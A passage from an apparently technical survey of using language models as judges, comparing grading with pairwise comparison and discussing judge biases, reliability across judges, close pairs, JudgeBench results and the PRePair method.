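The judges graded each answer once but made about two to five times as many comparisons as grades, and each comparison required reading two answers. A fair control would average several grades per answer. The extra comparisons could explain small differences, such as 0.88 against 0.85. They are less likely to explain a failure like phi-4's, because averaging repeated grades removes only the random part of a judge's error, and phi-4 made the same kind of mistake on many answers.

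That mistake concerned answers such as "I don't know". On SimpleQA, 2,018 of the 5,500 answers didn't attempt the question, and some Claude models declined up to 62% of the questions. phi-4 marked 1,547 of these non-answers as incorrect and only 3.7% as not attempted. The true ranking counted only accuracy on attempted questions, so phi-4 ranked systems that declined when unsure too low. In the pass-rate formula, this means that phi-4's standard varied between systems.

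This problem didn't affect the comparisons, because the researchers dropped every SimpleQA pair with an unattempted answer, leaving about 10,000 of the 27,500 possible pairs. Grading and comparison were therefore tested on different sets of answers, which probably explains much of phi-4's gap on SimpleQA. The same problem may have inflated gpt-oss-20b's 38.2%, but Remeli and Hardt break down the handling of non-answers only for phi-4. Rescoring the existing grades on attempted answers alone would show how much of comparison's lead remains.

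On the other four benchmarks, phi-4's tau was between −0.09 and 0.44 when it graded and between 0.51 and 0.91 when it compared. Non-answers are unlikely to explain the grading results, because the researchers kept only systems whose answers they could parse more than 90% of the time, and they dropped unattempted pairs only on SimpleQA. This is better evidence for comparison than the SimpleQA result, but it still comes from one judge with one grading prompt. In the test on replies to hateful posts, a new prompt was sometimes enough to make a useless grader useful.

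gemma-3-27b-it is the exception on SimpleQA, where grading gave a much better ranking than comparing. It was an extremely lenient grader that marked 91.3% of attempted answers correct. Its few "incorrect" marks went mostly to the right systems, though. The three least accurate systems got them on 7.6–21.6% of their answers, and the three most accurate on 1.2–2.2%. Remeli and Hardt regard this as a fortunate correlation unrelated to the judge's ability.

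Leniency alone wouldn't spoil a ranking, because it raises every system's pass rate. But gemma-3-27b-it also seems to have caught the weak systems' mistakes more often. The three best systems were wrong on at least 46% of the questions they attempted, so it could have caught no more than about 5% of their wrong answers. For the three worst, it caught roughly 8–24%, if most of its marks against them were deserved. Stronger systems' mistakes may have looked more plausible. This difference helps to rank the systems, but it makes the judge less useful for catching a strong system's errors.

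All these results are for systems that differ visibly in accuracy, because the researchers removed systems until no two were within one percentage point of each other. Putting the closest ones back on GSM8K raised the number of systems from 27 to 41 and lowered the tau for comparison from 0.85 to 0.82, but close pairs of individual answers are harder to judge.

### Verdicts on pairs with no right choice

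In about 58% of the comparisons, both answers were right or both were wrong. (Remeli and Hardt also put the share with exactly one right answer at 26–37%, which would raise the 58% to 63–74%.) Pairs with two right or two wrong answers contribute the last term of the win-rate formula. When the researchers ranked the systems using only these pairs, tau fell only from 0.80 to 0.68, even though such pairs might be expected to add noise or bias. The judge tended to favour the more accurate system even when its answer was no more correct.

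One reason was that some systems kept writing after their final answer, repeating it or inventing further questions and answers. Remeli and Hardt call this *echo*. They found it in 65% of answers on BIG-Bench Hard. The rate ranged from 0% for GPT-4o to 97.8% for Qwen3-0.6B, a very small model.

They then tested whether echo changes the verdict. They took 500 pairs in which neither answer had echo, appended the question and answer three times to one answer, and had o3 compare the pair again. o3 chose answer A 65% of the time in the original pairs, 29% when A had the echo and 81% when B had it. On the 108 pairs in which exactly one answer was right, o3 chose A only 7 points less often when A had the echo than when B had it, with an interval from 21 points less often to 6 points more often. Correctness evidently outweighed echo in these pairs, although the sample is too small to rule out a moderate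 effect of echo.

Echo helped the ranking because less accurate systems echoed more. A judge that favored answers without it had $h$ above 1/2 for the better system, which widened that system's lead. Echo wouldn't help rank frontier systems that all stop cleanly. A developer could also raise a weak system's rank, without making it more accurate, by cutting off its output after the final answer. If a judge falls back on a cue that is more common in the worse system's answers, the same term counts against the better system.

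The researchers also tried to remove some surface biases by adding terms to the Bradley-Terry model for answer length, headings, bold text, lists and whether the answer came from the judge's own model family. This improved the rankings only slightly, so these biases had little effect here. The test included neither systems trained to win comparisons nor answers containing text meant to distract the judge.

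Using only the pairs with exactly one right answer roughly halved the share of misordered systems on two benchmarks, from 7.4% to 3.4% on GSM8K and from 7.7% to 3.8% on BIG-Bench Hard. An operator can't do this without knowing which answers are right.

### Would another judge give the same ranking?

Without known answers, an operator can at least check whether a ranking depends on the choice of judge. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, measured this for grades and comparisons. Let $\sigma_s^2$ be the variance between the systems' average scores, and $\sigma_{sj}^2$ the variance that arises because particular judges favour particular systems. With one judge and an unlimited number of questions, the reliability of the scores can't exceed

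$$\frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_{sj}^2}$$

A value of 1 means every judge would separate the systems the same way, and 0.8 is a common minimum. More questions can't raise this ceiling, for the same reason they can't remove a judge's bias towards a system from its win rate.

Anand had nine judges grade 42 systems (14 models, each with three prompt configurations) from 0 to 5. Six were current-generation judges, and the other three were a deliberately weak judge, an older model and a duplicate of one judge served through another provider. Anand also calculated the ceilings for the six current-generation judges alone.

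| Questions | Ceiling with nine judges | Ceiling with six current judges |
|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | 0.600 | 0.798 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 0.706 | 0.829 |
| Anand's own selection | 0.746 | 0.929 |
| Arena-Hard | 0.792 | 0.918 |

Four judges compared 12 systems with a fixed baseline, GPT-4o mini, by saying whether each system's answer was better. They did this for 24 questions, seeing each pair of answers twice in each order. Anand dropped incomplete data, which left 11 systems and 19 questions. The ceiling was 0.986, with an interval from 0.934 to 1. At that ceiling, one judge would be enough to rank the systems reliably.

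Anand argues that the difference is larger than the uncertainty, because even the lower ends of the intervals for comparison exceed every ceiling for grading. That holds for the nine-judge ceilings, but without the 2023 models, the lower end for comparison was 0.824, which is below three of the four six-judge ceilings. The two arms also used different systems, questions and panels of judges, so this was not a matched test.

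Better grading instructions can recover part of the difference. On the same MT-Bench questions, systems and judges, replacing the general 0–5 rubric with the benchmark's own prompt, a 1–10 scale, and reference answers for some subjects raised the ceiling from 0.623 to 0.798. However, someone using a weak judge may not have reference answers.

The order of the answers also affected the comparisons. A system won 8.6 percentage points more often when the judge saw its answer first. The median difference in win rate across 53 published claims that one system beat another was 7.0 points, so showing answers in only one order could produce a larger difference than the typical claim. The advantage of being shown first varied between systems and reached 25 points for one, so subtracting a constant wouldn't correct it.

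Han and Kim (2026) found in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* that rankings can vary widely with the choice of judge, which is a reason not to rely on one judge even when it compares in both orders. They had five models judge 4,000 pairs of responses from nine systems, then compared each judge's Bradley-Terry ranking with one built from users' votes on the same pairs. The rank correlation with the users' ranking (tau) was 0.89 for both Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, 0.67 for both Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5, and 0.17 for GPT-6 Luna.

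More verdicts helped only when the judge already leaned the right way. On 23 pairs of systems with a clear human preference, Haiku and Flash-Lite each needed 25 verdicts per pair to match that preference reliably on 22 pairs. Luna did not reliably match it on 16 of the 23, even with as many as 100 verdicts per pair. Adding a second judge from another provider screened out most of Luna's wrong conclusions. When Luna and Haiku both found a clear winner and agreed on it, they were right in seven of eight cases, but this method gave no conclusion for the other 15 pairs. Agreement between judges also did not guarantee a correct result, since Haiku and Flash-Lite were both wrong on the same pair.

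These votes record what users preferred, so they don't show which judge was best at recognising correct answers. Luna also ran with its reasoning turned off. Anand's judges may have agreed more because the systems they compared ranged from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-5.4 mini, and differences that large are easy to detect. Reliability can also rise much faster than accuracy. When Anand applied grading to summaries that experts had scored, increasing from one judge and 10 items to nine judges and 50 items raised reliability from 0.711 to 0.959, but tau with the experts' ranking rose only from 0.596 to 0.710.

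### When every system fails

The win-rate formula contains the difference between two systems' accuracies but not their level. If the judge behaves the same way, two systems that are right 95% and 85% of the time will have the same expected results as two that are right 15% and 5% of the time. The Bradley-Terry model uses only those results, so it gives both pairs the same relative strengths. It can't show when all the systems are inaccurate, which Remeli and Hardt call "collective incompetence". On SimpleQA, the most accurate system was right on only 53.8% of the questions it attempted, and a correct ranking would also have put it first at 5% or 95%, as long as the others did worse.

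A reliability ceiling of 0.986 does not protect against this. Anand's formula measures relative error, which leaves out the judge's overall leniency and the difficulty of the questions because both affect all systems alike. They would matter if the operator wanted to compare a system's score with a fixed standard.

Grades contain some information about how accurate the systems are, but a weak judge's grades can also hide that all of them are doing poorly. For example, gemma-3-27b-it marked 91.3% of the attempted SimpleQA answers correct, even though no system was right on more than 53.8%. To turn a pass rate into an accuracy, the operator has to know $H$ and $F$, and measuring them requires answers that someone has checked.

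The operator could also tie the ranking to a known level of accuracy by including a reference system whose accuracy has been measured on checked answers. If the reference answers half of the database questions correctly and beats all three repair systems by a clear margin, none of the three is likely to be fit for use. This works only if the judge treats the reference like the other systems, without favouring its style, and only on questions for which someone can establish the right answer.

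## When the candidates are nearly identical

Remeli and Hardt kept the systems in their rankings at least one percentage point apart in accuracy. An operator who asks one strong model for two diagnoses of the database fault can't guarantee such a gap, and the two answers may look almost the same. Comparing them is hopeless if they are equally good, but it can be easy if they share nearly every sentence and only one is right.

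### Close in quality or close in wording

If two diagnoses are equally good, no judge can beat chance at picking the better one. In the error model, a tiny difference in quality raises the judge's accuracy only slightly above chance.

Suppose that two diagnoses match word for word, except that the database driver releases a lock before writing in one and after writing in the other. Only one can be right, so the quality gap is large. A judge that grades them separately may skim past that sentence both times, but a judge that reads them together is more likely to notice it because nothing else differs.

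The error model can represent this. It assumed that a judge misreads each answer independently, but a judge will probably misread a shared passage in the same way both times, and such errors cancel in a comparison. If the answer-specific errors correlate at $\rho$, their difference has variance $2s_e^2(1-\rho)$, so

$$P(\text{comparison right}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{D}{\sqrt{2s_e^2(1-\rho)}}\right)$$

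With $s_e = 1$ and invented values for the rest, the accuracies are:

| Quality gap $D$ | Unrelated texts ($\rho = 0$) | Nearly identical texts ($\rho = 0.9$) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.1 | 53% | 59% |
| 1 | 76% | 99% |

Similar wording helps the judge only if one candidate is better than the other, and even then the judge has to know which account of the lock is true.

Nearly identical pieces of code can be easy or hard to compare. *JEV-as-a-Judge* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-6 Astra and JEV, a cheap service that returns a verdict and its probability without an explanation. Both were right on 99–100% of pairs of correct and buggy code when the bug was visible in the text. On pairs from programming contests, where a judge has to trace what the program does, JEV was 21.4 points less accurate than GPT-6. The matched pairs in PERSEVALBENCH, with one planted error each,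 were fairly easy to compare, like the code pairs with visible bugs.

### Asking the same judge fifty times

In *The Coin Flip Judge?*, Yagubyan (2026) tested what judges do when two answers are close in quality. Each of the 29 questions had one response from GPT-4o-mini and one from GPT-4o, chosen so that both were good. Two judges each compared every pair 50 times and graded every response 50 times on a 10-point scale. The *flip rate* is the share of a judge's 50 comparisons of a pair that differ from its most common verdict on that pair.

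| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4.1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Mean gap between the two responses' average grades | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| Mean flip rate | 13.3% | 13.9% |
| Median flip rate | 4% | 6% |
| Highest flip rate | 46% | 56% |
| Questions with a flip rate above 20% | 8 of 29 | 8 of 29 |

Neither judge graded one model's responses significantly higher than the other's (p = 0.827 and p = 0.126), yet both usually named a winner.

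If two responses both deserve a 9, giving each a 9 is correct, but naming either one the winner is a mistake. The mistake is harmless if the operator only needs a response to send, but it matters if the operator counts the win as evidence that one response, or the model that wrote it, is better, because a single verdict doesn't show whether the two were equally good or one was clearly better.

Repeating the comparison makes the verdict more stable. A single comparison matched the majority verdict from all 50 in 86.6% of cases, and reaching 95% took 11 comparisons. But if the responses are equally good, a stable majority shows only that the judge breaks ties consistently.

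The experiment doesn't establish that every pair was equal. The significance tests pool all 29 questions, so a lead for GPT-4o on one question can offset a lead for GPT-4o-mini on another. Repeated grades of the same response had a standard deviation of about 0.6, so the averages of 50 grades for two equal responses would typically differ by about 0.1. The gaps of 0.19 and 0.36 are larger, which suggests that the judges distinguished the responses in some pairs. The grades also averaged 9.3 and 9.4, close to the top of the scale, where small differences are hard to express. Equal grades can come from a judge that barely uses its scale, like the judges in Alali and colleagues' study that gave every reply the same grade.

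The prompt also allowed a tie, so the judges weren't strictly forced to choose. "Tie" was never GPT-4o-mini's most common verdict on a question, but it was GPT-4.1-mini's on three. One of those three had the 56% flip rate, which Yagubyan describes as worse than a coin toss. With three possible verdicts, that rate means the judge called a tie 44% of the time and split the rest between the two responses. The order of the responses also varied between repetitions, so order may have caused some of the flips. Turning off random sampling reduced the mean flip rates to 2.8% and 7.9%.

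### One right answer and one wrong one from the same model

Two answers can also look equally good to a judge when one is right and the other wrong. Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) built the *JudgeBench* test from such pairs. They sampled several answers from GPT-4o to hard questions with checkable solutions, discarded the questions it always got right or always got wrong, and paired a right answer with a wrong one. The 350 pairs cover knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. Since one model wrote both answers, a judge couldn't rely much on differences in style. The researchers also removed answers that had failed only because of their format, since the format would have given the judge a shortcut.

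GPT-4o scored 56.6% as the judge, which is more impressive than Tan and colleagues' description, "slightly better than guessing", suggests. Under their scoring rule, the judge saw each pair in both orders and got no credit if its verdicts conflicted, so tossing a coin for each verdict would score 25%. A judge that made the same choice in both orders, but for reasons unrelated to correctness, would score about 50%.

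Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.3% when judging pairs of GPT-4o's answers, but only 44.8% on pairs built the same way from its own answers. The pairs come from questions that the answering model answers inconsistently, which tend to be the ones it finds hard. An operator choosing between two samples from one model should therefore be wary of using that model as the judge.

The pairs are no longer hard for the best judges. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol each scored 93.1% in Li and colleagues' test, while GPT-4.1 mini scored 64.0%. These judges saw each pair in one random order, so guessing would score 50% and the figures aren't comparable with those from 2024. GPT-6 Astra is also far stronger than GPT-4o, which wrote the pairs, so its score is little evidence about judges that are weaker than the author.

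*J1* (Whitehouse, Wang and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to that situation, and it tested both formats on the same pairs. It used Llama 3.1 8B without extra training, and at both 8B and 70B it trained one model to compare and another to grade, using the same 22,000 pairs. It tested all of them on JudgeBench and on PPE Correctness, a set of about 12,700 pairs with answers from four models.

The paper counts tied grades and order-dependent comparisons as errors. The last two columns give effective pairwise accuracy, calculated from the paper's figures. For the trained 8B comparison judge, the table uses the version that Whitehouse and colleagues rewarded for being right in both orders.

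| Judge and test | Comparing, ties as errors | Grading, ties as errors | Comparing, ties as half | Grading, ties as half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained 8B, JudgeBench | 32.3% | 46.3% | 54.9% | 59.8% |
| Trained 8B, JudgeBench | 45.4% | 57.7% | 58.5% | 61.7% |
| Trained 70B, JudgeBench | 60.0% | 60.0% | 70.8% | 68.3% |
| Untrained 8B, PPE | 30.2% | 42.9% | 54.4% | 55.5% |
| Trained 8B, PPE | 43.9% | 53.8% | 58.3% | 58.5% |
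| Trained 70B, PPE | 61.2% | 65.0% | 72.6% | 71.9% |

On JudgeBench, the untrained model is 14 points more accurate when grading than when comparing, but the gap shrinks to 5 points when ties count as half. With 350 pairs, each accuracy has a standard error of up to 2.7 points, so the 5-point gap could be due to chance. On the much larger PPE set, the two formats' accuracies are within about a point of each other for every judge. Comparison therefore gave the 8B judges no clear advantage at telling right answers from wrong ones. The error model predicts this result if the judges mainly fail by missing mistakes.

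Grading can work well on these pairs when the judge is good enough. *Structured Multi-Criteria Evaluation of Large Language Models with Fuzzy Analytic Hierarchy Process* (He, Smirnov and colleagues, 2026) used 1–10 scores on the 350 JudgeBench pairs and 270 similar pairs written by Claude. The scores agreed with the correct answer on 69.8% of pairs when gpt-oss-20b was the judge and 87.4% when Qwen3.5-35B was. The paper didn't test plain comparisons, so it doesn't show which format was better.

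### Two proofs that both fail

Grading is clearly the easier task when both answers are bad for obvious reasons. Suppose a model has to prove that if $n^2$ is even, then $n$ is even, and it produces two attempts:

- The first lists 4, 16 and 36, observes that their square roots 2, 4 and 6 are all even, and concludes that the claim always holds.
- The second assumes that $n$ is even, writes $n = 2k$, and shows that $n^2 = 4k^2$ is even.

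Suppose a judge sees two attempts to prove the same claim, where the first only checks three examples and the second proves the converse, which is a different statement. The judge can reject each attempt by noticing one flaw, without knowing a correct proof. Asking which is better isn't useful, because neither proves the claim. A judge that has to choose may well pick the second because it contains algebra.

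In the error model, suppose the pass mark is 7 out of 10 and both attempts deserve a 3. Even a noisy judge, with $s_b$ and $s_e$ both equal to 1.5, correctly rejects each attempt 97% of the time, but when it compares them, it picks each one half the time. If the second attempt deserves an extra half point for the algebra, the judge prefers it 59% of the time but still rejects it 95% of the time.

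An operator who sees the grades knows to ask for another proof, but a training method that learned from the comparison would reinforce one failed proof over the other.

### Which errors a ranking can absorb

Brocai and Becker (2026), in *Pair Difficulty Matters*, argue that researchers give close pairs too much weight. A judge looks unreliable when its choice changes with the order of the outputs, but most of these changes occur on close pairs, where a mistake hardly affects a ranking.

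Their argument starts from the Bradley-Terry model. If items $i$ and $j$ have strengths $s_i$ and $s_j$, then

$$\ln P(i \succ j) - \ln P(j \succ i) = s_i - s_j$$

Reversing a verdict therefore changes how well the results fit the items' true strengths by exactly the gap between those strengths. Under the model, either verdict is ordinary noise when the gap is 0.1, but the wrong verdict is strong evidence of a judge's error when the gap is 3.

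The usual measure of ranking accuracy, Spearman's rank correlation, also barely penalises small displacements. In a ranking of 200 items, swapping two neighbours lowers a perfect correlation by 0.0000015, while swapping the first and last items lowers it by 0.059.

In a simulation, Brocai and Becker created judges that each agreed with human choices on exactly 60% of pairs but erred on different pairs. The judges that erred mostly on distant pairs produced much worse rankings, even though their overall accuracy was the same.

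The researchers then had six small models rank 200 school texts by how easy they are to understand, and 200 student essays by quality. The table shows the results for four of the models on the school texts. "Close" pairs are the quarter of pairs with the smallest gaps in teachers' ratings, and "distant" pairs are the quarter with the largest.

| Judge | Same verdict in both orders, close pairs | Same verdict in both orders, distant pairs | Rank correlation with teachers |
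|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 72% | 90% | 0.691 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 66% | 96% | 0.825 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 9% | 46% | 0.676 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 57% | 96% | 0.830 |

Gemma 3 4B kept its verdict on only 22% of all pairs and GPT-5.4 nano on 78%, but the two ranked the texts about equally well. Across the 12 combinations of judge and dataset, ranking accuracy had a correlation of 0.897 with consistency on distant pairs but only 0.245 with consistency on close pairs, which was not statistically significant. With only 12 data points from six models, the test could have missed a moderate relationship. The result still supports assessing a judge separately at each quality gap.

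The argument holds when an operator ranks many items that vary widely in quality and compares each with many others. It is much less reassuring when the operator wants the best of several good answers, because then every pair may be close. A mistake costs the size of the gap, so the expected loss from one comparison is

$$D \times \Phi\!\left(-\frac{D}{\sigma_o}\right)$$

where $\sigma_o$ is the noise in the judge's comparisons. This is never more than about $0.17\,\sigma_o$, and it approaches zero as the answers become equally good. Each mistake is cheap, but the comparisons then add little to picking at random, and the operator is paying for them. If the judge breaks ties by length, it will also push every choice in the same direction.

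A mistake on a pair that looks close is harmless only if the answers actually are close in quality. A weak judge can see two JudgeBench answers as nearly equal even though one is right and the other wrong, and choosing the wrong diagnosis of a database fault may do the operator serious harm. Brocai and Becker measured closeness by human ratings, so the judge's indecision can't be used in place of those ratings. They acknowledge that close pairs matter more when ranking leading models of similar ability. If the operator has to approve a single answer, other comparisons can't offset the error, as they can in a ranking.

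### What to do with a close pair

An operator should allow ties and check that the judge uses them, because the prompt's wording can discourage them. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* used a comparison prompt that required GPT-5 to always choose unless the responses were "truly indistinguishable", which may help explain why it so rarely called a tie. A simple check is to put the same answer in both positions, where "tie" is the only correct verdict. Swapping the order of the answers also reveals ties that the judge doesn't declare.

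Evaluations should report accuracy separately for different quality gaps, because a single average depends on the mix of close and distant pairs. Suppose a judge is right on 55% of close pairs and 95% of distant ones. It would score 85% on a test set where 25% of the pairs are close, but the same judge's accuracy would fall to 59% if 90% of the pairs it compares in use are close.

When one answer is right and the other is wrong, the gap between them is nominally always the same, so Li and colleagues measured difficulty by how many of 13 other judges got an item wrong. JEV and GPT-6 were almost perfect on items that all 13 got right. JEV was 13.1 points behind GPT-6 on items that three to five judges got wrong, and 15.3 points behind on items that six to nine got wrong.

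When a verdict flips with the order, the operator can have the judge grade both answers against the pass mark:

- If both pass clearly, either will do, and the operator can take the shorter or cheaper one.
- If both fail clearly, the operator should reject both.
- If only one passes, or either is near the mark, the pair should go to a stronger judge or a person.

Separate grades don't depend on the order, but grading both answers in one prompt, as in *MENLO*, might separate them better.

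Li and colleagues tested the last step, passing undecided pairs to a stronger judge. JEV judged each pair in both orders, and GPT-6 took over when JEV's average confidence was below a threshold fixed in advance. On 1,610 pairs from RewardBench and JudgeBench, GPT-6 judged 31%. The combination was 0.9 points more accurate than GPT-6 alone and cost 41% as much. The saving depends on how many pairs are hard. On two new sets of right and wrong answers, the combination matched GPT-6's accuracy, but GPT-6 judged 74% of the pairs, so the cost fell by only about a quarter.

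This method requires a judge that is less confident when it is likely to be wrong. JEV met that condition on preference pairs, where only 3 of its 95 order-dependent verdicts had a confidence of 0.9 or more. JEV, GPT-4.1 mini and GPT-5.4 did not meet it when they looked for hallucinations in general responses without a reference text. They agreed with human labels only 53.5–56.0% of the time, but their average confidence was between 0.91 and 0.96, so a threshold of 0.9 would have accepted many of their mistakes. The operator can check for this overconfidence by labelling some local examples before setting the threshold. In Li and colleagues' simulations, about 100 labels and a cautious choice of threshold cut the risk of losing more than two points of accuracy from about 45% to about 5%.

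## When the judge is swayed by style, length or order

A judge that can't tell which of two answers is correct will usually pick one anyway, and the visible differences between them can then decide. Suppose the small model from the database example has to compare these two diagnoses:

- "The driver probably retries failed writes without checking whether the first attempt went through. I'd confirm that in the log before changing anything."
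- "The root cause is index corruption. Rebuild the index immediately and the losses will stop."

The diagnosis about retries is right, but the judge lacks knowledge of how the driver handles them. If it grades each diagnosis alone, both may seem plausible and get a 7. When it reads them together, the most obvious difference is that one is worded tentatively and the other confidently, and it may well choose the confident one.

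The error model needs a few more quantities to cover this. Let $k$ be the share of the quality gap $D$ that the judge can detect, $F$ the stylistic advantage of the worse answer, and $w$ the judge's sensitivity to style. Then

$$P(\text{comparison right}) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{kD - wF}{\sigma_o}\right)$$

where $\sigma_o$ is again the noise in the judge's comparisons. In an invented example, $D$ and $\sigma_o$ are both 1 and $wF$ is 0.5. A judge that detects the whole gap is right 84% of the time when the styles match and 69% when style favours the worse answer. A judge that detects only a fifth of the gap drops from 58% to 38%, so it would do better by tossing a coin.

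Style can also sway grades, and ranking two answers by their grades follows a similar formula. Comparison is more vulnerable than grading only if $w$ is larger when the judge reads both answers together, and two studies suggest that it often is.

### Changing the tone and keeping the content

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, rewrote responses to add a distractor, a feature that should not affect the verdict. The distractors were an assertive tone, long-winded and complex wording, and flattery. The judges were Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen 2.5 3B and Qwen 2.5 72B. Each judge compared every pair in both orders and graded each response from 1 to 7.

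One experiment used 400 prompts with formatting rules that a program could check, such as answering in exactly three paragraphs. Judges had to assess only whether a response followed those rules. Each prompt had an original response and a rewritten one, and both followed all the rules, so a tie was the correct verdict. Judges gave the two responses equal grades in 85–93% of cases. When asked to compare them, they chose a tie in only 2–7%, although the prompt offered that option, and they tended to favour the rewritten response.

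Another experiment used real answers from MT-Bench, a question set introduced by Zheng and colleagues. The researchers took the answer a judge had rejected, had OpenAI's o3-mini rewrite it without changing or correcting its facts, and asked the judge again. The table shows how often the judge switched to the rewritten answer, averaged over the three distractors.

| Judge | Switched when comparing | Switched when grading |
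|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 32.8% | 9.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37.8% | 8.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 38.0% | 10.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 32.3% | 8.9% |

On average, the judges switched in about 35% of comparisons and 9% of gradings. Size made no consistent difference. In comparisons, the larger Llama switched more often than the smaller one, but the larger Qwen switched less often than its smaller version.

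These figures probably exaggerate how much less style affects a judge when it grades. A switch counted only if the rewritten answer's grade rose above the other's, so a rise that only produced a tie didn't count. Ties also seem to have been common. The researchers used a probability-weighted average of the possible grades. Such averages should almost never be identical, so the researchers presumably rounded them before counting ties, which can hide a small preference for an assertive answer. *Louder, Longer, Livelier* (2026) found a similar pattern in models that judge speech. Every judge that compared clips preferred those made 6 decibels louder, while grades often showed no such preference.

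A switch also isn't necessarily a mistake, because the judge's original choice may have been wrong. But Tripathi and colleagues also tested pairs in which one response followed all the formatting rules and the other broke one, two or three of them. The judges usually identified the better response whether they were comparing or grading, especially when the other response broke several rules. When the researchers made the worse response more assertive, the two large judges became much less accurate at comparing, particularly if that response broke only one or two rules. Their grading stayed about as accurate as before.

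### Ordinary pairs and misleading pairs

If better answers usually look better, a judge that relies on appearance will often be right. In *The Comparative Trap*, Jeong, Park and colleagues (2025) tested judges on both ordinary pairs and pairs built to mislead them. The ordinary pairs included 358 chat pairs from RewardBench. The misleading ones were 319 pairs from LLMBar-Adversarial, in which one output follows the instruction and the other looks polished but departs from it. Grades on both sets were probability-weighted averages, so coarse scores can't explain the differences.

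| Judge | Ordinary, grading | Ordinary, comparing | Misleading, grading | Misleading, comparing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 75.7% | 88.0% | 52.4% | 36.1% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | – | – | 61.4% | 48.6% |
| GPT-4o mini | 91.9% | 96.1% | 78.1% | 68.0% |
| GPT-4 | 88.5% | 95.8% | 82.8% | 77.7% |
| GPT-4o | 90.2% | 93.9% | 87.8% | 85.9% |

GPT-3.5 Turbo gained 12 points from comparing on ordinary pairs and lost 16 on misleading ones, while GPT-4o gained 4 points and lost 2. The results on ordinary pairs give some support to the popular claim that weak judges benefit most from comparing, but on misleading pairs the weakest judges lost the most. Weak judges may rely more on visible contrasts between outputs, which would help them when those contrasts track quality and hurt them otherwise.

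Jeong and colleagues also compared the judges' verdicts with 1,131 human judgments of MT-Bench answers. The four GPT models' agreement with people was 5 to 17 points higher when they compared answers than when they graded them. Llama 3.1 8B's agreement was 12.6 points higher when it graded them. A small judge may therefore do worse by comparing even when nobody has designed the answers to mislead it.

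Model size has a less clear effect on misleading pairs than overall ability does. Llama 2 13B was right in 32.0% of comparisons, and Jeong and colleagues' 2024 version of the paper reports 29.8% for Llama 2 70B. Both models picked the misleading output about twice as often as the correct one.

Judges sometimes fail in these ways even after noticing the flaw. The researchers asked a judge to describe the strengths and weaknesses of both outputs before choosing, and then read 100 of its explanations for wrong verdicts. In 64 of them, the judge had correctly described what was wrong with the output it chose. It often noticed the mistake but gave it too little weight, whereas in the error model, the main danger for a weak judge is missing the mistake.

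People may not have the same weakness. In *Peering Through Preferences*, human annotators rated denser responses higher but preferred accuracy when they compared two.

### Reading each answer alone before comparing

Jeong and colleagues propose a remedy called PRePair, short for "pointwise reasoning within a pairwise evaluation framework". It works in three steps:

1. The judge reads the instruction and one answer, and writes a short assessment of that answer.
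2. In a separate call, it does the same for the other answer.
3. It then receives the instruction, both answers and both assessments, and chooses the better answer.

In one of their examples, the task is to give an example that illustrates artificial intelligence. One output lists applications in several industries, and the other describes a robot vacuum cleaner. GPT-3.5 Turbo chose the list when it reasoned about both outputs together, because the list covered more. When it assessed the list alone, it identified that the task called for a single example, and then chose the vacuum cleaner.

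The paper reports that PRePair improves average accuracy on misleading pairs by 24.48%. The researchers calculated this relative gain by dividing each judge's improvement by its original accuracy and averaging the six results. The average gain is 11.1 percentage points.

| Judge | Comparing | PRePair | Gain, points | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 36.1% | 54.2% | 18.2 | 50% |
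| Claude 3 Haiku | 40.8% | 53.6% | 12.9 | 32% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.6% | 70.8% | 22.3 | 46% |
| GPT-4o mini | 68.0% | 78.1% | 10.0 | 15% |
| GPT-4 | 77.7% | 80.9% | 3.1 | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 85.9% | 86.2% | 0.3 | 0.4% |
| Average | 59.5% | 70.6% | 11.1 | 24.48% |

The figure for Llama 3.1 8B is uncertain. Another table in the paper gives its accuracy when comparing as 61.4%, the same as its accuracy when grading, and that row may be mislabelled. If 61.4% is correct, the average gain falls to about 9 points, and comparing did not reduce this judge's accuracy in the first place.

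When the judges explained their reasoning with both answers in view, their average accuracy fell slightly, to 57.7%, so writing more before choosing isn't enough to produce the gain. Accuracy rose to 62.6% when they wrote a separate assessment of each answer but could still see both. Hiding the other answer during each assessment added the remaining 8 points. Separate assessments also helped the weakest judges in *REIFE*.

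On misleading pairs, PRePair mostly restores the accuracy the judge would have had by grading. Excluding Llama 3.1 8B, its accuracy was within 2 points of grading's for every judge tested with both methods. Unlike grading, it loses little accuracy on ordinary pairs compared with plain comparison. On MT-Bench, the four GPT judges averaged 65% with PRePair, 66% with plain comparison and 55% with grading. An operator who doesn't know whether the answers will be misleading could therefore reasonably choose PRePair.

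PRePair needs three calls per pair, while plain comparison needs one, but the operator can reuse its assessment of each answer. For 100 answers, 100 assessments are enough for all 4,950 comparisons. GPT-3.5 Turbo did about as well when it first wrote its own criteria for the task, scoring 53.9%, as it did with PRePair. Combining the two methods raised its score to 58.3%.

### Incidental style and optimised style

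These results seem to conflict with Remeli and Hardt's finding that correcting for style barely changed their rankings of systems. The findings differ largely because nobody had tuned the systems Remeli and Hardt ranked to appeal to the judge. Incidental differences in style can average out over many questions, or they can correlate with quality, as repetition after the final answer did.

The formula at the start of this section shows that style bias does much more harm when it consistently favours the worse system than when it varies randomly. The judge that detects a fifth of the gap is right 58% of the time when the styles match. If $wF$ varies randomly around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5, so that style favours each answer equally often, accuracy falls only to 57%. If $wF$ is always 0.5 in favour of the worse system, accuracy falls to 38%. Across a thousand comparisons, the better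 system will almost certainly win in the first case and the worse system in the second.

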